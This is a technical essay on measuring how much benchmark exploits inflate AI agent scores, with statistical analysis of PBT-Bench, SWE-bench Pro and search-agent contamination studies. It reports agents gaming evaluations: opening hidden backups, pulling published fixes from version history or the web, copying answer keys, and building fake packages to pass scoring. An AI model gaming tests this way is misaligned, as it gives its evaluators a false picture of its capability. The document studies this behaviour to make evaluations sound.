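If the repaired harness deletes every backup, a new run that still matches one of the detector's search patterns for reading a backup is probably a false flag. For example, the agent may have searched for a backup and found none. The new runs therefore give a rough estimate of how often the detector raises false flags.

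A confirmed exploit in the new runs means the harness still has a leak. The evaluator should close it and start the whole rerun over, because repeating only the runs that used the leak would again favor the luckier runs.

### Replacing the old records

A run's record includes its score, transcript, cost, number of tool calls and the files the agent wrote. All of these have to change together, or a reader may find a transcript that doesn't match the score beside it. Jing and colleagues report that no run from the old harness remains in the affected groups. Counting the runs can catch mistakes in the merge. On PBT-Bench, 4,128 old runs and 672 new ones should add up to 4,800, with three in each of the 1,600 groups.

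The old records are still needed to compare exploited runs with clean ones, and they let other researchers handle the exploited runs differently. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026) describes a suitable method for replaced runs, which is to archive both records and keep a separate list of which one counts. If each record also includes its date and harness version, anyone can rebuild the results from before the merge.

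### The failure sample that PBT-Bench did not update

Results calculated before the merge can disagree with the merged data. To study why agents miss bugs, Jing and colleagues sampled 320 failures, 20 from each of the 16 conditions, before they merged the reruns. Each failure was a case where a run's tests missed a particular bug. Of the 320 failures, 28 came from runs in groups that they later replaced, and in 11 of those cases the replacement run found the bug. Their analysis therefore includes 11 failures that appear as successes in the released data.

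Jing and colleagues disclose this and measure its effect. Without the 28 cases, the most common type of failure stays the same in every condition, and the overall shares for each prompt change by at most one percentage point. The conclusions hold, but an automatic check would have caught the problem. If one program produces every table, sample and chart from the merged records, the evaluator can rerun it after the merge. Any sample that people have examined by hand needs a list of its run identifiers, so that the program can report which runs no longer count.

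The 11 successes also show how retrying failures can inflate scores. All 28 cases had failed when Jing and colleagues sampled them, and 39% succeeded on a second attempt, even though the agents could no longer access the backups. Rerunning only failures would therefore have raised the scores even while removing an exploit. Jing and colleagues avoided this by rerunning whole groups regardless of their scores.

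### Runs that the harness stopped

A change of infrastructure caused the fault that stopped agents midway in a later PBT-Bench evaluation. When the harness finished, it sent a command to stop every agent workspace on the machine, including those belonging to other processes. Jing and colleagues had used Apptainer, a program for isolating workspaces, for the 4,800 main runs, and the command had no effect there. For the later runs they switched to Docker, a similar program in which the command worked. They at first mistook the interruptions for connection failures, but later used the runs' end times to identify the 106 they excluded.

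Jing and colleagues checked whether the exclusions had made the benchmark easier by looking at how the original 16 conditions had done on the affected problems. Average recall was 56.9% on those problems and 59.3% on all 100, so the affected problems were only slightly harder than average. But this check compares problems, so it cannot show whether the stopped runs were going worse than other runs on the same problem.

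The lower bound of 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 counts its 23 excluded runs, out of 400, as zero. If all 23 had found every bug, the average would have been 82.3%, which is the upper bound. The published 81.2% could be up to 4.7 points too high but at most 1.1 points too low.

The uncertainty is much larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under a shortened version of the Hypothesis prompt. That condition had one run per problem, and 22 of the 100 runs were interrupted. The published average is 79.3%, but the bounds are 61.8% and about 84%, too far apart to show whether shortening the prompt made a difference. The harness caused the interruptions, so even the strictest retry rule above for such faults would have allowed a rerun. Repeating the 22 runs would have cost about $46 at Sonnet 4.6's earlier average cost under the full prompt.

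## What comparing exploited and clean runs on the same problem can show

A mixed group is a set of runs by one model on one problem under one prompt, in which only some runs exploited the benchmark. Comparing the exploited runs with the clean ones takes little extra work because the runs already exist, and the result appears to measure how much the exploit helped. Jing and colleagues made this comparison in PBT-Bench's 160 mixed groups, reported a p-value of 0.31, and concluded that exploitation had "no detectable causal effect" on recall.

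The word "detectable" is fair, although the test could have missed a modest effect. "Causal" is much harder to defend, because the runs that opened a backup may have differed in other ways from the other runs on the same problem.

### How the paired test works

For each mixed group, the evaluator subtracts the average score of the clean runs from the average score of the exploited runs. In the earlier invented group, the two clean runs scored 0.5 and the exploited run scored 1.0, so the difference is +0.5. If exploited runs score no better or worse than the clean runs in their group, the differences should scatter around zero.

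Jing and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works with the order of the differences by size, so a few extreme values can't dominate the result. Here it is on seven invented groups, each from a problem with four bugs:

| Group | Exploited runs | Clean runs | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | +0.5 | 5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.75 | +0.125 | 1.5 |
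| C | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.125 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | none |
| E | 0.75 | 0.25, 0.75 | +0.25 | 3 |
| F | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.75 | −0.375 | 4 |
| G | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | 6 |

The usual version of the test drops group D, whose difference is zero, and ranks the other six differences by size, ignoring the sign. Groups B and C tie for ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5. The ranks add up to 15.5 for the positive differences and 5.5 for the negative ones.

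If exploitation made no difference, each of the six signs would be equally likely to be plus or minus, which gives 64 equally likely patterns. The negative ranks add up to 5.5 or less in 11 of these patterns, and the positive ranks do in another 11, so the p-value is 22/64, or 0.34.

That is close to PBT-Bench's 0.31, but the exploited runs in these seven groups scored 16 points higher on average. With six usable groups, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if all six differences have the same sign.

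Zeros and ties must be common on PBT-Bench, because a problem has fewer than four bugs on average, so recall can take only a few values. Jing and colleagues don't report how many of the 160 differences were zero. If a third were, the usual version of the test, which drops zeros, would use only about 107 groups. Another version keeps the zeros while assigning ranks, which changes the p-value in the invented example to 0.38.

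The test also assumes that the differences would be symmetric around zero if the exploit did nothing. Comparing one run with the average of two can break this assumption when scores are skewed. Suppose the exploit is useless and nearly all runs pass, but in 99 groups exactly one of the three runs fails. The exploited run would fail in about 33 of those groups, giving a difference of −1. In the other 66 or so, a clean run would fail, giving a difference of +0.5.

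These differences average zero, but the negative ranks add up to 2,739 and the positive ranks to 2,211, so the test is biased toward finding the exploit harmful. An evaluator can avoid this bias by shuffling the flags among the runs within each group many times and counting how often the shuffled flags give an average difference at least as large as the real one.

### Half of the flagged runs are outside the test

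The test leaves out groups in which all three runs were flagged, because they have no clean run for comparison. By the counts inferred earlier, PBT-Bench had 64 such groups, which contain 192 of the 383 flagged runs, or just over half. The other 191 flagged runs come from 129 groups with one flagged run and 31 groups with two. The test compares them with the 289 clean runs in the same groups.

The missing runs may well have gained more or less from the backups than the runs compared here. If a model opened a backup in all three attempts, the backup may have been easy to spot, or the problem may have been so hard that the model searched everywhere. An exploit can also raise the score more on a hard problem.

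Sibling studies in medicine have the same gap, because a family can contribute to the comparison only if its children differ in exposure. Sjölander, Öberg and Frisell (2022), in *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies*, show that such a comparison estimates a weighted average of the effects in different families. In one of their examples, the average effect in the whole population is exactly zero, but the sibling comparison converges to 0.4 because the families with larger effects also vary more in exposure.

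Suppose on PBT-Bench the backups added 20 points to every run in the 64 fully flagged groups and nothing to runs in the mixed groups. The average gain per flagged run would be 10 points, and the average over the whole benchmark would be 0.8 points too high. The paired test would show no effect, however many mixed groups it included.

### What pairing removes and what it leaves

The exploited and clean runs being compared share the same problem, model and prompt, so an exploited run can't look better merely because it came from a stronger model or an easier problem. On PBT-Bench, all the compared runs also used the old harness, before the repair.

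Comparing the runs doesn't explain why one opened the backup and another on the same problem did not. An agent whose tests keep passing when they should fail may start looking for other sources of information. If the agents that exploit are the stuck ones, their runs were already likely to score low, which offsets some or all of the exploit's gain in the comparison.

Doctors' choices create the same bias in medical data. *Sibling Comparisons to Account for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Ahlqvist, Lee and Chiu, 2026) gives the example of an aggressive treatment that doctors use mostly for patients with a poor prognosis. A simple comparison of outcomes makes the treatment look less beneficial than it is.

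The bias can also go in the other direction, overstating how much the exploit helped. A thorough agent reads more files, so it is more likely to come across a backup, and it may also write better tests. If so, its runs would score higher than clean runs on the same problem even if the backup contained nothing useful.

In the notation used for the invented condition, clean runs average a, contaminated runs average c, and contaminated runs would have averaged b without the exploit. When all problems are equally hard, the expected paired difference is

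c − a = (c − b) − (a − b)

The first term on the right is the effect of exploitation. The second is the selection gap d, which is how much worse the contaminated runs would have done even without exploitation. The evaluator observes only the left side.

| Scenario | a | b | c | Paired difference | Effect of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck agents exploit, original numbers | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
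| Stuck agents exploit, weaker exploit | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Thorough agents exploit, useless exploit | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0 |

In the second scenario, the exploit raises the scores of failing runs to the level of the clean runs. The expected paired difference is therefore zero, even though exploitation added 30 points to every run that used it. Collecting more groups would only make the evaluator more confident that the difference is zero.

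Both kinds of selection are plausible on PBT-Bench, and each prompt may have encouraged a different one. The open-ended prompt tells the agent to begin by inspecting the library's source files, so a thorough agent could find a backup during its normal work. The Hypothesis prompt tells the agent not to read the source code while it studies the documentation, so an agent that opened a backup may have done so later, after its tests found nothing. If so, pooling the prompts would mix an upward bias with a downward one, and the two could partly cancel. Reporting the test separately for each prompt would show whether the paired differences have opposite signs.

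It also helps to know when the agent opened the file. An agent that opened a backup in its first few commands had little time to get stuck, so a comparison limited to such runs is less affected by that bias, though not by the one from thoroughness. In the labelled runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through, late enough for many agents to have run into trouble first.

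### What epidemiologists learned from siblings

Sibling studies use the same logic as mixed groups. For example, a mother may take the painkiller acetaminophen for many days during one pregnancy and not during another. Comparing rates of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder between such siblings removes the influence of everything about the mother that stayed the same, but not of things that changed between the pregnancies, such as the illness she took the drug for.

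A paired comparison can be more biased than an unpaired one, even though pairing removes some of the bias. *Sibling comparison designs* (Frisell, Öberg and colleagues, 2012) shows this for studies that compare siblings. Pairing increases the bias from causes that siblings don't share. If siblings resemble each other less in the confounding causes than in the exposure, the paired estimate is always more biased than the unpaired one.

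Some models presumably open backups out of habit, whether or not the run is going well. All three of their runs on a problem tend to be flagged, so pairing excludes these groups because they have no clean run to compare. In the mixed groups that remain, events within a run had the most influence on whether the agent opened the file, and those events are also the most likely to affect the score.

On PBT-Bench, the flags of two runs in the same group are strongly correlated, at about 0.55 based on the inferred counts. Luck within a run isn't shared at all. If luck were the only source of bias, the result from Frisell and colleagues would imply that the paired comparison is worse than comparing all flagged runs with all unflagged ones. But models and problems also differ enormously on this benchmark, and pairing removes those differences. The paired test is therefore probably still better, though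 pairing alone doesn't guarantee that.

### Mistaken flags hide more of an effect within pairs

Frisell and colleagues also found that random errors in measuring the exposure weaken a paired estimate more than an unpaired one. Here, the exposure is whether a run was flagged as exploiting the benchmark. If the detector mislabels one run in a group that is all exploited or all clean, the group looks mixed, and the test uses it even though it contains no real contrast.

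PBT-Bench had roughly 4,400 clean runs. If the text search had wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would have produced about 44 false flags, nearly all in groups with no contaminated run. About 40 of the 160 mixed groups would then compare clean runs with other clean runs, so a real paired difference of 10 points would appear as about 7.5. In an unpaired comparison, the 44 runs would make up a smaller share of the 383 flagged runs, and the 10 points would appear as about 8.9.

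Missed runs cause a similar problem. If all three runs in a group read the backup but the search missed one, the group appears to have two exploited runs and one clean run. Some of the 31 groups with two flagged runs could be like this.

Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, simulated the problem in families. They gave the exposure a true effect of 0.3, with no confounding, and added random measurement error. In the most extreme case shown, 40% of the variation in measured exposure was error, and the siblings' measured exposures correlated at 0.6. The siblings' true exposures were therefore identical, so any measured difference between them was error, and the sibling comparison gave an effect of zero. A researcher could easily have taken this as proof that the original association came from family background.

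It therefore makes sense to read the transcripts in the mixed groups before interpreting a paired test on flagged runs. On PBT-Bench, that would mean reading 480 runs, a tenth of the total. A reader who doesn't see the scores can correct false flags and missed exploits without biasing the comparison.

### Why p = 0.31 is weak evidence of no effect

Even without selection or mistaken flags, a p-value of 0.31 would reveal little about the size of the effect. It means that if the true paired difference were zero and the test's other assumptions held, a result at least this far from zero would occur 31% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 31% chance that the exploit had no effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this error among 25 common misinterpretations, along with the belief that a large p-value is evidence for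 no effect. Often a p-value is large because the data are too noisy to distinguish zero from many other values.

The average difference in the PBT-Bench comparison has a standard error of s/√160, where s is the standard deviation of the 160 differences. Jing and colleagues don't report s. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true average difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for significance at the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). These figures are for a test of the average, but the Wilcoxon test has similar power if the differences are roughly bell-shaped.

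| Assumed s | Half-width of the 95% confidence interval | Smallest difference found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 30 points | 4.6 points | 6.6 points |
| 40 points | 6.2 points | 8.9 points |

An s of 30 points is a reasonable guess but may be a little low. The earlier control-sample calculation assumed that single runs on a problem vary by 30 points. If so, the difference between one run and the average of two others varies by about 37 points, which makes the smallest detectable difference about 8 points.

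With s = 30, detecting a difference of 2 points with 80% power would take about 1,760 mixed groups, more than the 1,600 groups in the benchmark. The comparison was therefore very unlikely to detect a difference that small.

A confidence interval shows more than the p-value. Greenland and colleagues explain that a 95% interval contains the effect sizes that a test would not reject at the 5% level. With s = 30, a p-value of 0.31 corresponds to an estimated difference of about 2.4 points. Jing and colleagues don't say which kind of run scored higher. If the exploited runs did, the interval extends from about −2.2 to +7.1 points, and a true difference of 4.8 points would fit the data as well as zero. If the clean runs did, the signs reverse.

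### A small effect on the average

An undetected difference of this size matters much less for the published scores than for a single run. If all 383 flagged runs had gained 6.6 points, the average over all 4,800 runs would have been only about half a point too high, far less than the 3.8-point margin around a typical condition's average. But in a condition where half the runs were flagged, the error would be 3.3 points, enough to matter for a close comparison between models or prompts.

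Selection could hide a much larger effect. With d = 0.3, as in the invented condition, the effect of exploitation would be 30 points larger than the paired difference. At PBT-Bench's overall rate of flagged runs, this would add 2.4 points to the benchmark average, about five times the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. There is no evidence that d was that large on PBT-Bench, but the paired test can't exclude it. Not knowing why agents opened the backups is therefore a bigger weakness than the limited number of groups.

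### Testing for a difference too small to matter

An evaluator who wants to show that the paired difference is negligible can use an equivalence test. No statistical procedure on a sample can confirm a difference of exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, but an equivalence test can reject differences large enough to matter. The evaluator first has to decide how large a difference would matter. In trials for lower back pain, for example, researchers treat 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale as the smallest important difference because patients begin to say they feel slightly better at that point.

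*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the common procedure of two one-sided tests. The evaluator uses one to test whether they can reject a difference at or above the upper bound, and the other to test whether they can reject a difference at or below the lower bound. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they can treat the difference as practically equivalent to zero. Checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds gives the same result.

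A natural way to set the bounds for a benchmark is by the effect on the published score. Suppose that an error of one point in the overall average is the smallest that would matter. With 8% of runs flagged, an average difference of 12.5 points per flagged run would produce that error. With s = 30 and an estimate of +2.4 points, the 90% interval runs from −1.5 to +6.3, well inside ±12.5. The PBT-Bench data may well therefore support equivalence at this level, which is a stronger and more useful result than "no detectable effect".

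The same data would not support equivalence for a condition in which half the runs had flags. In that condition, a difference of only 2 points per flagged run produces an error of one point, and the interval extends well beyond 2 points. Even bounds of ±5 points would be too tight, because with s = 30 the test needs about 310 groups for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero.

Lakens recommends setting the bounds in advance, because otherwise an evaluator can choose bounds that contain the interval after seeing it. The test can show that c − a is small, but c − b remains unknown.

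### Groups that share a problem

These intervals treat the 160 mixed groups as independent, but they probably aren't. The flags came from six models under two prompts, so several mixed groups may share a problem. How much a backup helps may depend on the problem, since one backup might reveal an obvious bug and another only a confusing change. The benefit would then be similar for every model that attempted the same problem.

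If the 160 groups came from 40 problems, with four groups each, and the differences for groups on the same problem had a correlation of 0.2, they would carry about as much information as 100 independent groups. With s = 30, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power would rise from 6.6 to 8.4 points.

Jing and colleagues recognize this issue elsewhere in the paper. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the Hypothesis prompt, the interval around the average is ±3.3 points if they treat every run separately and ±4.1 if they keep the runs of each problem together. To compare the two prompts, they draw whole problems at random with replacement, recalculate the difference, and repeat this 2,000 times to get an interval. The same method would suit comparing exploited and clean runs. The interval might widen less there, since subtracting scores within a group already removes the effect of the problem's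 difficulty.

### A planted leak that the paired comparison missed

Researchers can rarely check a paired comparison against the truth, because they don't know how much the leak raised the score. Opoku and Banahene (2026) could check theirs in *CleanScore* because they planted the leaks themselves. They studied leaks in training data, where a model learns from benchmark questions before the evaluation. Their audit takes a model's accuracy on the published wording of each question and subtracts its accuracy on fresh rewrites that have the same answer. As with run groups, this removes the effect of the question's difficulty.

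One experiment used a language model with 1.6 billion parameters and 200 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. The model was trained on 100 of the questions with their correct answers, and the other 100 were controls. Relative to the controls, accuracy rose by 49 percentage points on the leaked wording and by 51 points on the rewritten questions. The paired gap was therefore −2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −11 to +7.

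The leak had a very large effect, but it helped the model about equally on the leaked questions and the rewritten ones. The rewrites changed the question but kept the answer options word for word, so a memorized answer worked on either version. After training, the model correctly answered all 100 leaked questions and 98 of the rewritten ones. The gap would probably have counted as negligible in an equivalence test with bounds of ±10 points.

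When Opoku and Banahene also reworded the answer options, the leak still raised accuracy by about 20 points, averaged over four training runs. A control run with the same training procedure but no leaked questions changed accuracy by at most 2 points, so the procedure doesn't explain the gains.

The gap was larger on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but the audit still missed an estimated 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%. Across four models, each trained four times, leaking a problem raised accuracy by 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on rewrites that the model had never seen. For one model the audit's gap had the wrong sign, at −3.3 points, although the leak had raised its accuracy on the leaked wording by 18 points.

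Opoku and Banahene's result shows that subtraction removes any benefit the two sides share, because their model carried its memory into both versions of a question. It doesn't suggest that the comparison missed three quarters of the backup's effect in PBT-Bench, where a clean sibling that never read the backup couldn't benefit from it. Runs in a group could still share a benefit if the detector missed a contaminated sibling, or if one run left notes where another could read them.

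Opoku and Banahene also show how to estimate what a test could have detected, without having to guess s. They resampled the gaps in their real data, added an advantage of known size, and counted how often the audit detected it. With 200 questions, the confidence interval detected an added 10-point advantage in at least 95% of simulated audits. Their stricter rule for claiming contamination, which also required ruling out ordinary differences between original and rewritten questions, detected it in only 5% to 11%.

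An evaluator with the old PBT-Bench scores could do the same for the Wilcoxon test. They would shuffle the flags within each group to remove any real difference between flagged and clean runs, add found bugs to the runs that now have flags, and count how often the test gives p < 0.05 over repeated shuffles. This accounts for the actual zeros, ties and group sizes, and requires no new agent runs.

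### Claims the test can and cannot support

If s was about 30 points and the flags were mostly right, PBT-Bench's paired test supports the following claims:

- In the mixed groups, the runs that read a backup scored within about 7 points of their clean siblings on average.
- The difference was probably not as large as 10 points, since the test would have found one of that size about 99% of the time.
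- Giving the 191 flagged runs in mixed groups the average score of their siblings would have changed the overall benchmark average by about 0.1 points, and by less than 0.3 at the far end of the interval.

It does not support these claims:

- Reading a backup did not help the agents that read it. To find that out, an evaluator needs a design that switches the leak off.
- The backups had no effect in the 64 groups where all three runs read one.
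- The leak left every condition's average, or the difference between the two prompts, unchanged.
- The original scores needed no correction, as the label "hygiene measure" implies.

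## Experiments that do measure the effect of an exploit

Comparing runs within a group can be biased because the agents determine which runs use the exploit. The evaluator can remove this bias by running the same condition on all the problems twice, once on a harness that leaves the exploit open and once on one that closes it, and counting every run regardless of what the agent did. Apart from chance, both sets then contain the same mix of stuck, thorough, lucky and unlucky runs.

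The effect of availability is the difference between the two averages, which is 0.76 − 0.61 = 0.15 in the invented condition. We can calculate it without a detector because we don't have to know which runs used the exploit.

Dividing by the share of runs that used the exploit gives the average effect of exploitation:

(0.76 − 0.61) / 0.3 = 0.5 = c − b

The 70% of runs that don't use the exploit should score the same on either harness, so the other 30% must account for the whole difference. Medical statisticians use the same division in trials where only some of the patients offered a treatment take it. The paired comparison would have given 0.2 for the same condition.

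### What the division assumes

The division requires an accurate share of contaminated runs. If the true share is 0.30 and the detector catches only 80% of those runs, the measured share is 0.24 and the estimated effect of exploitation is 0.63 instead of 0.5. False flags raise the measured share and so lower the estimate.

The closed harness also has to block every route to the exploit. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* describes a repair to a SWE-bench Pro task that blocked access to a hidden test through the version history but left a readable copy elsewhere in the workspace. Replaying the recorded exploit failed, but one of seven new attempts found the copy. Suppose a tenth of all runs in the invented condition still get around the repair and gain as much as before. The closed average is then 0.66, and dividing the drop of 0.10 by 0.3, the original share of contaminated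 runs, gives only 0.33. The evaluator should instead divide by the drop in that share, from 0.3 to 0.1, which gives 0.5 again.

The division also assumes that the open leak doesn't affect runs that never use it, and that closing it doesn't remove anything agents use legitimately. Forbidding the exploit in the prompt, as in Dreadnode's experiment, is a weaker way to close the leak, for the reasons given earlier.

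Runs with the leak open and runs with it closed should take place over the same period to avoid drift. A design from *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) could help, although that paper concerns leaks in training data. Singh trained pairs of adapters (small sets of extra model weights) and exposed exactly one adapter in each pair to each family of tasks. Exposure raised accuracy in both model families and both kinds of task tested. To apply this design to a harness, the evaluator could leave the leak open on a random half of the problems in the first batch and on the other half in the second. Every problem would then have runs with and without the leak, and drift between the batches would largely cancel out.

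### Why rerunning only the flagged groups spoils the comparison

An evaluator can underestimate an exploit's effect by rerunning the affected groups on a repaired harness and dividing the drop in score on the same problems by the share of contaminated runs. In the invented condition, with three runs per group, this gives about 0.40 instead of 0.5.

| What the evaluator reruns | Old average | New average | Drop | Share contaminated | Drop divided by share |
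|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 100% | 0.29 |
| Affected groups | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 46% | 0.40 |
| Whole condition | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 30% | 0.50 |

As explained earlier, the old runs in the affected groups had worse luck than average. Without the exploit, they would have averaged 0.56. The new runs have ordinary luck and average 0.61, so the measured drop is too small. If the exploit had been useless, the same calculation would have put its effect at −0.10, making it look harmful. As with the merged averages, the bias disappears if agents exploit only because a problem is hard.

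Comparing the old runs with their replacements is still better than the paired test. On PBT-Bench, the group counts imply that comparing the 672 old runs this way would understate the effect of exploitation by at most about 0.34d, where d is the selection gap, while the paired test understates it by d. If d is 0.3, the error is at most about 10 points instead of 30. The evaluators need only the scores of the replaced runs, though any drift between the dates of the original runs and the reruns would also affect the result.

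### Cursor's standard and strict harnesses

The Cursor study that Jain reports is the largest open-and-closed comparison of coding agents discussed here. Cursor sells a coding agent and its own model, Composer 2.5, so it has a commercial interest in how benchmarks rank models. The post also recommends Cursor's own benchmark, which uses private code. But the findings are unflattering to Composer 2.5, which had the largest drop in the study.

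Cursor's strict harness blocks two ways an agent could find the published fix. It deletes the project's version history before the agent starts and restores it for scoring. It also blocks internet access, except to a list of sites where agents can download software packages. Cursor reran SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages, in this harness and compared the scores with those from its standard harness.

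| Benchmark | Model | Standard | Strict | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

The drops on SWE-bench Pro are too large to be due to chance. With one run on each of the 731 problems, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 points for Opus 4.8 and 5 for Composer 2.5.

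The earlier figure, that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, comes from a language model that audited 731 runs without seeing whether they had passed. Counting those successes as failures would have given a score of about 32%, but Opus 4.8 scored 73% under the strict harness, where it could no longer look up the fix. If the harness changed nothing else, Opus 4.8 would have solved about three quarters of the problems in those successes without retrieving the fix.

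The 63% can't be used as the divisor because it is a share of successful runs rather than of all runs. The auditor found that Opus 4.8 had taken the fix from the web in 57% of runs and from the version history in 9%. Depending on how many runs did both, between 57% and 66% retrieved it. Dividing 14.1 points by these shares gives an average effect of 21 to 25 points per contaminated run. Directly comparing the pass rates of contaminated and clean runs would be far more sensitive to this overlap. Contaminated runs passed 21 points more often than clean runs if 57% of runs were contaminated, but 12 points less often if 66% were.

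On SWE-bench Multilingual, closing the leaks also changed the ranking. Opus 4.6 (max) rose from 15th to 8th of the 18 listed configurations, although its score barely changed, and Composer 2.5 fell from 9th to last. On the strict harness, less than two points separate 8th place from 15th, so Opus 4.6's exact rank means little. Composer 2.5's fall is more informative, because its score dropped by 7.5 points while most of its neighbors lost less than four.

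Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro also dropped by less than one point, but this doesn't show that the model never looked up answers. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports an audit by the company Datacurve in which about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes on that benchmark used a fix from the version history. The model may have retrieved fixes mostly for problems it could solve anyway, or it may have cheated less in Cursor's runs. Jain notes that the amount of cheating depends on the prompt and increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. We therefore can't safely divide the drop in one team's runs by the contamination rate in another's.

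### Honest uses that the strict harness blocked

Cursor's strict harness blocked access to the published fixes, but it also stopped agents from reading a library's documentation, searching for an error message or checking whether other users had reported the same problem, as a programmer with internet access can. It also removed the older version history, which an agent could use honestly to see why someone had written a piece of code. The drops in the table include the effect of losing this help, so Jain calls them a "proxy" for the effect of the leaks.

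The small drops for Opus 4.6 suggest that honest web access helped little on these benchmarks, at least for that model. Other models may use the web more. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which describes a repaired version of the benchmark, gives some evidence on this. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the repository that the problem came from. So at most seven runs used those sites only for something else. The count doesn't cover documentation or other websites.

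Cutting off the network can also change what agents do. Dan and colleagues found that some agents that couldn't download a software package built a fake one, which passed when the scorer ran in the agent's own workspace. They now apply the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project before scoring, and the fakes fail there. Without that step, the runs without network access would have contained a new exploit. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* describes a task in which agents had to reconstruct a robot's geometry and three models had copied a published description. After the evaluators blocked the network, only one of nine new attempts passed. The agent that passed tried and failed to install a standard geometry library, then wrote its own program to read the files. Some of the difficulty of the task without network access came from losing the library.

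Blocking only the material that contains the solution gives a cleaner estimate of an exploit's effect. The maintainers of SWE-bench, for instance, now remove only the later repository history that contains the fixes, so agents can still consult the earlier history. For web access, the evaluator could add a third set of runs in which agents can browse everything except pages that contain the solution. The difference in scores between these runs and those with full web access would measure the effect of the leaked solutions, and the difference between these runs and those with no web access would measure the effect of legitimate browsing.

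An evaluator who wants only a score from a sealed environment doesn't need to separate the effect of the exploit from the effect of legitimate internet use. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write software documentation, blocks internet access, although it acknowledges that access can be valuable in ordinary use. In 31% of runs on an earlier version, the agent had retrieved the published change on which the problem was based.

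### Blocking one source of leaked answers

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, tried a narrower repair on search agents. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on three sets of questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent's search returned a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3% of questions overall, with rates of 3.4% on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions) and 1.0 to 1.2% on SimpleQA (short factual questions).

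Han and colleagues first compared accuracy on contaminated and uncontaminated questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was more than 10 points higher on the contaminated questions for one agent and 20 points higher for another. Those questions might have been easier, so they blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy dropped by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added about half a point to the overall score.

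The two methods gave different results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Blocking the site lowered the accuracy of Sonar Deep Research, Perplexity's most thorough agent, on the questions where it had found a leaked copy. But accuracy was no higher on contaminated questions than on the others, so that comparison alone could have made the leak seem harmless.

The experiment has some of the weaknesses of rerunning only flagged runs, because it used questions chosen for having been contaminated the first time. Luck matters less here if some questions lead to Hugging Face on nearly every search. The samples are also small, with about 80 contaminated questions per agent on Humanity's Last Exam, so the 95% margin of error for one agent's drop is roughly 15 points if the two runs of a question are independent. The block didn't cover copies on other websites, so the drop may understate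 how much leaked answers raised scores.

Han and colleagues added further restrictions for this reason. Limiting search to pages from before each benchmark's release lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, which suggests that later pages helped, perhaps because they discussed or copied the questions. Turning search off reduced Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam by about two thirds. An evaluator who closed the exploit by turning search off would have attributed that whole drop to the leak, although blocking Hugging Face caused only a modest drop.

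Two later studies of search agents used different methods. *Glasseek* (2026) also measured accuracy on the leaked subset before and after adding defenses, and found noticeable drops for several models. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* instead compared accuracy on contaminated and clean questions, assuming they were about equally hard, and reported inflation of up to 4%. Its own results cast doubt on that assumption. On one set of medical exam questions, an agent was right 62% of the time when it found a question's wording without the answer, but 84% of the time when it found only links to the benchmark. Finding the wording is unlikely to have made the agent less accurate, and a more likely explanation is that harder questions led to longer searches.

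The same study includes a small comparison with search on and off. Gemini Deep Research found pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. Even if the leaked answers caused the whole difference, they raised accuracy on those 60 questions by only about 3 points, because the model could already answer nearly all the questions without search.

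### Answer keys in the workspace

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports much larger effects from a company's tests of agents that review legal and commercial documents. In early runs, agents could browse a workspace that contained saved results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. Some agents opened these files and copied the answers. Wahi compared the exploited runs with runs in a clean setup without file tools or the saved results.

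| Test suite | Cases | Passed, exploited | Passed, clean | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 47 | 32 | 31.9 |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 17 | 6 | 64.7 |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 17 | 12 | 29.4 |
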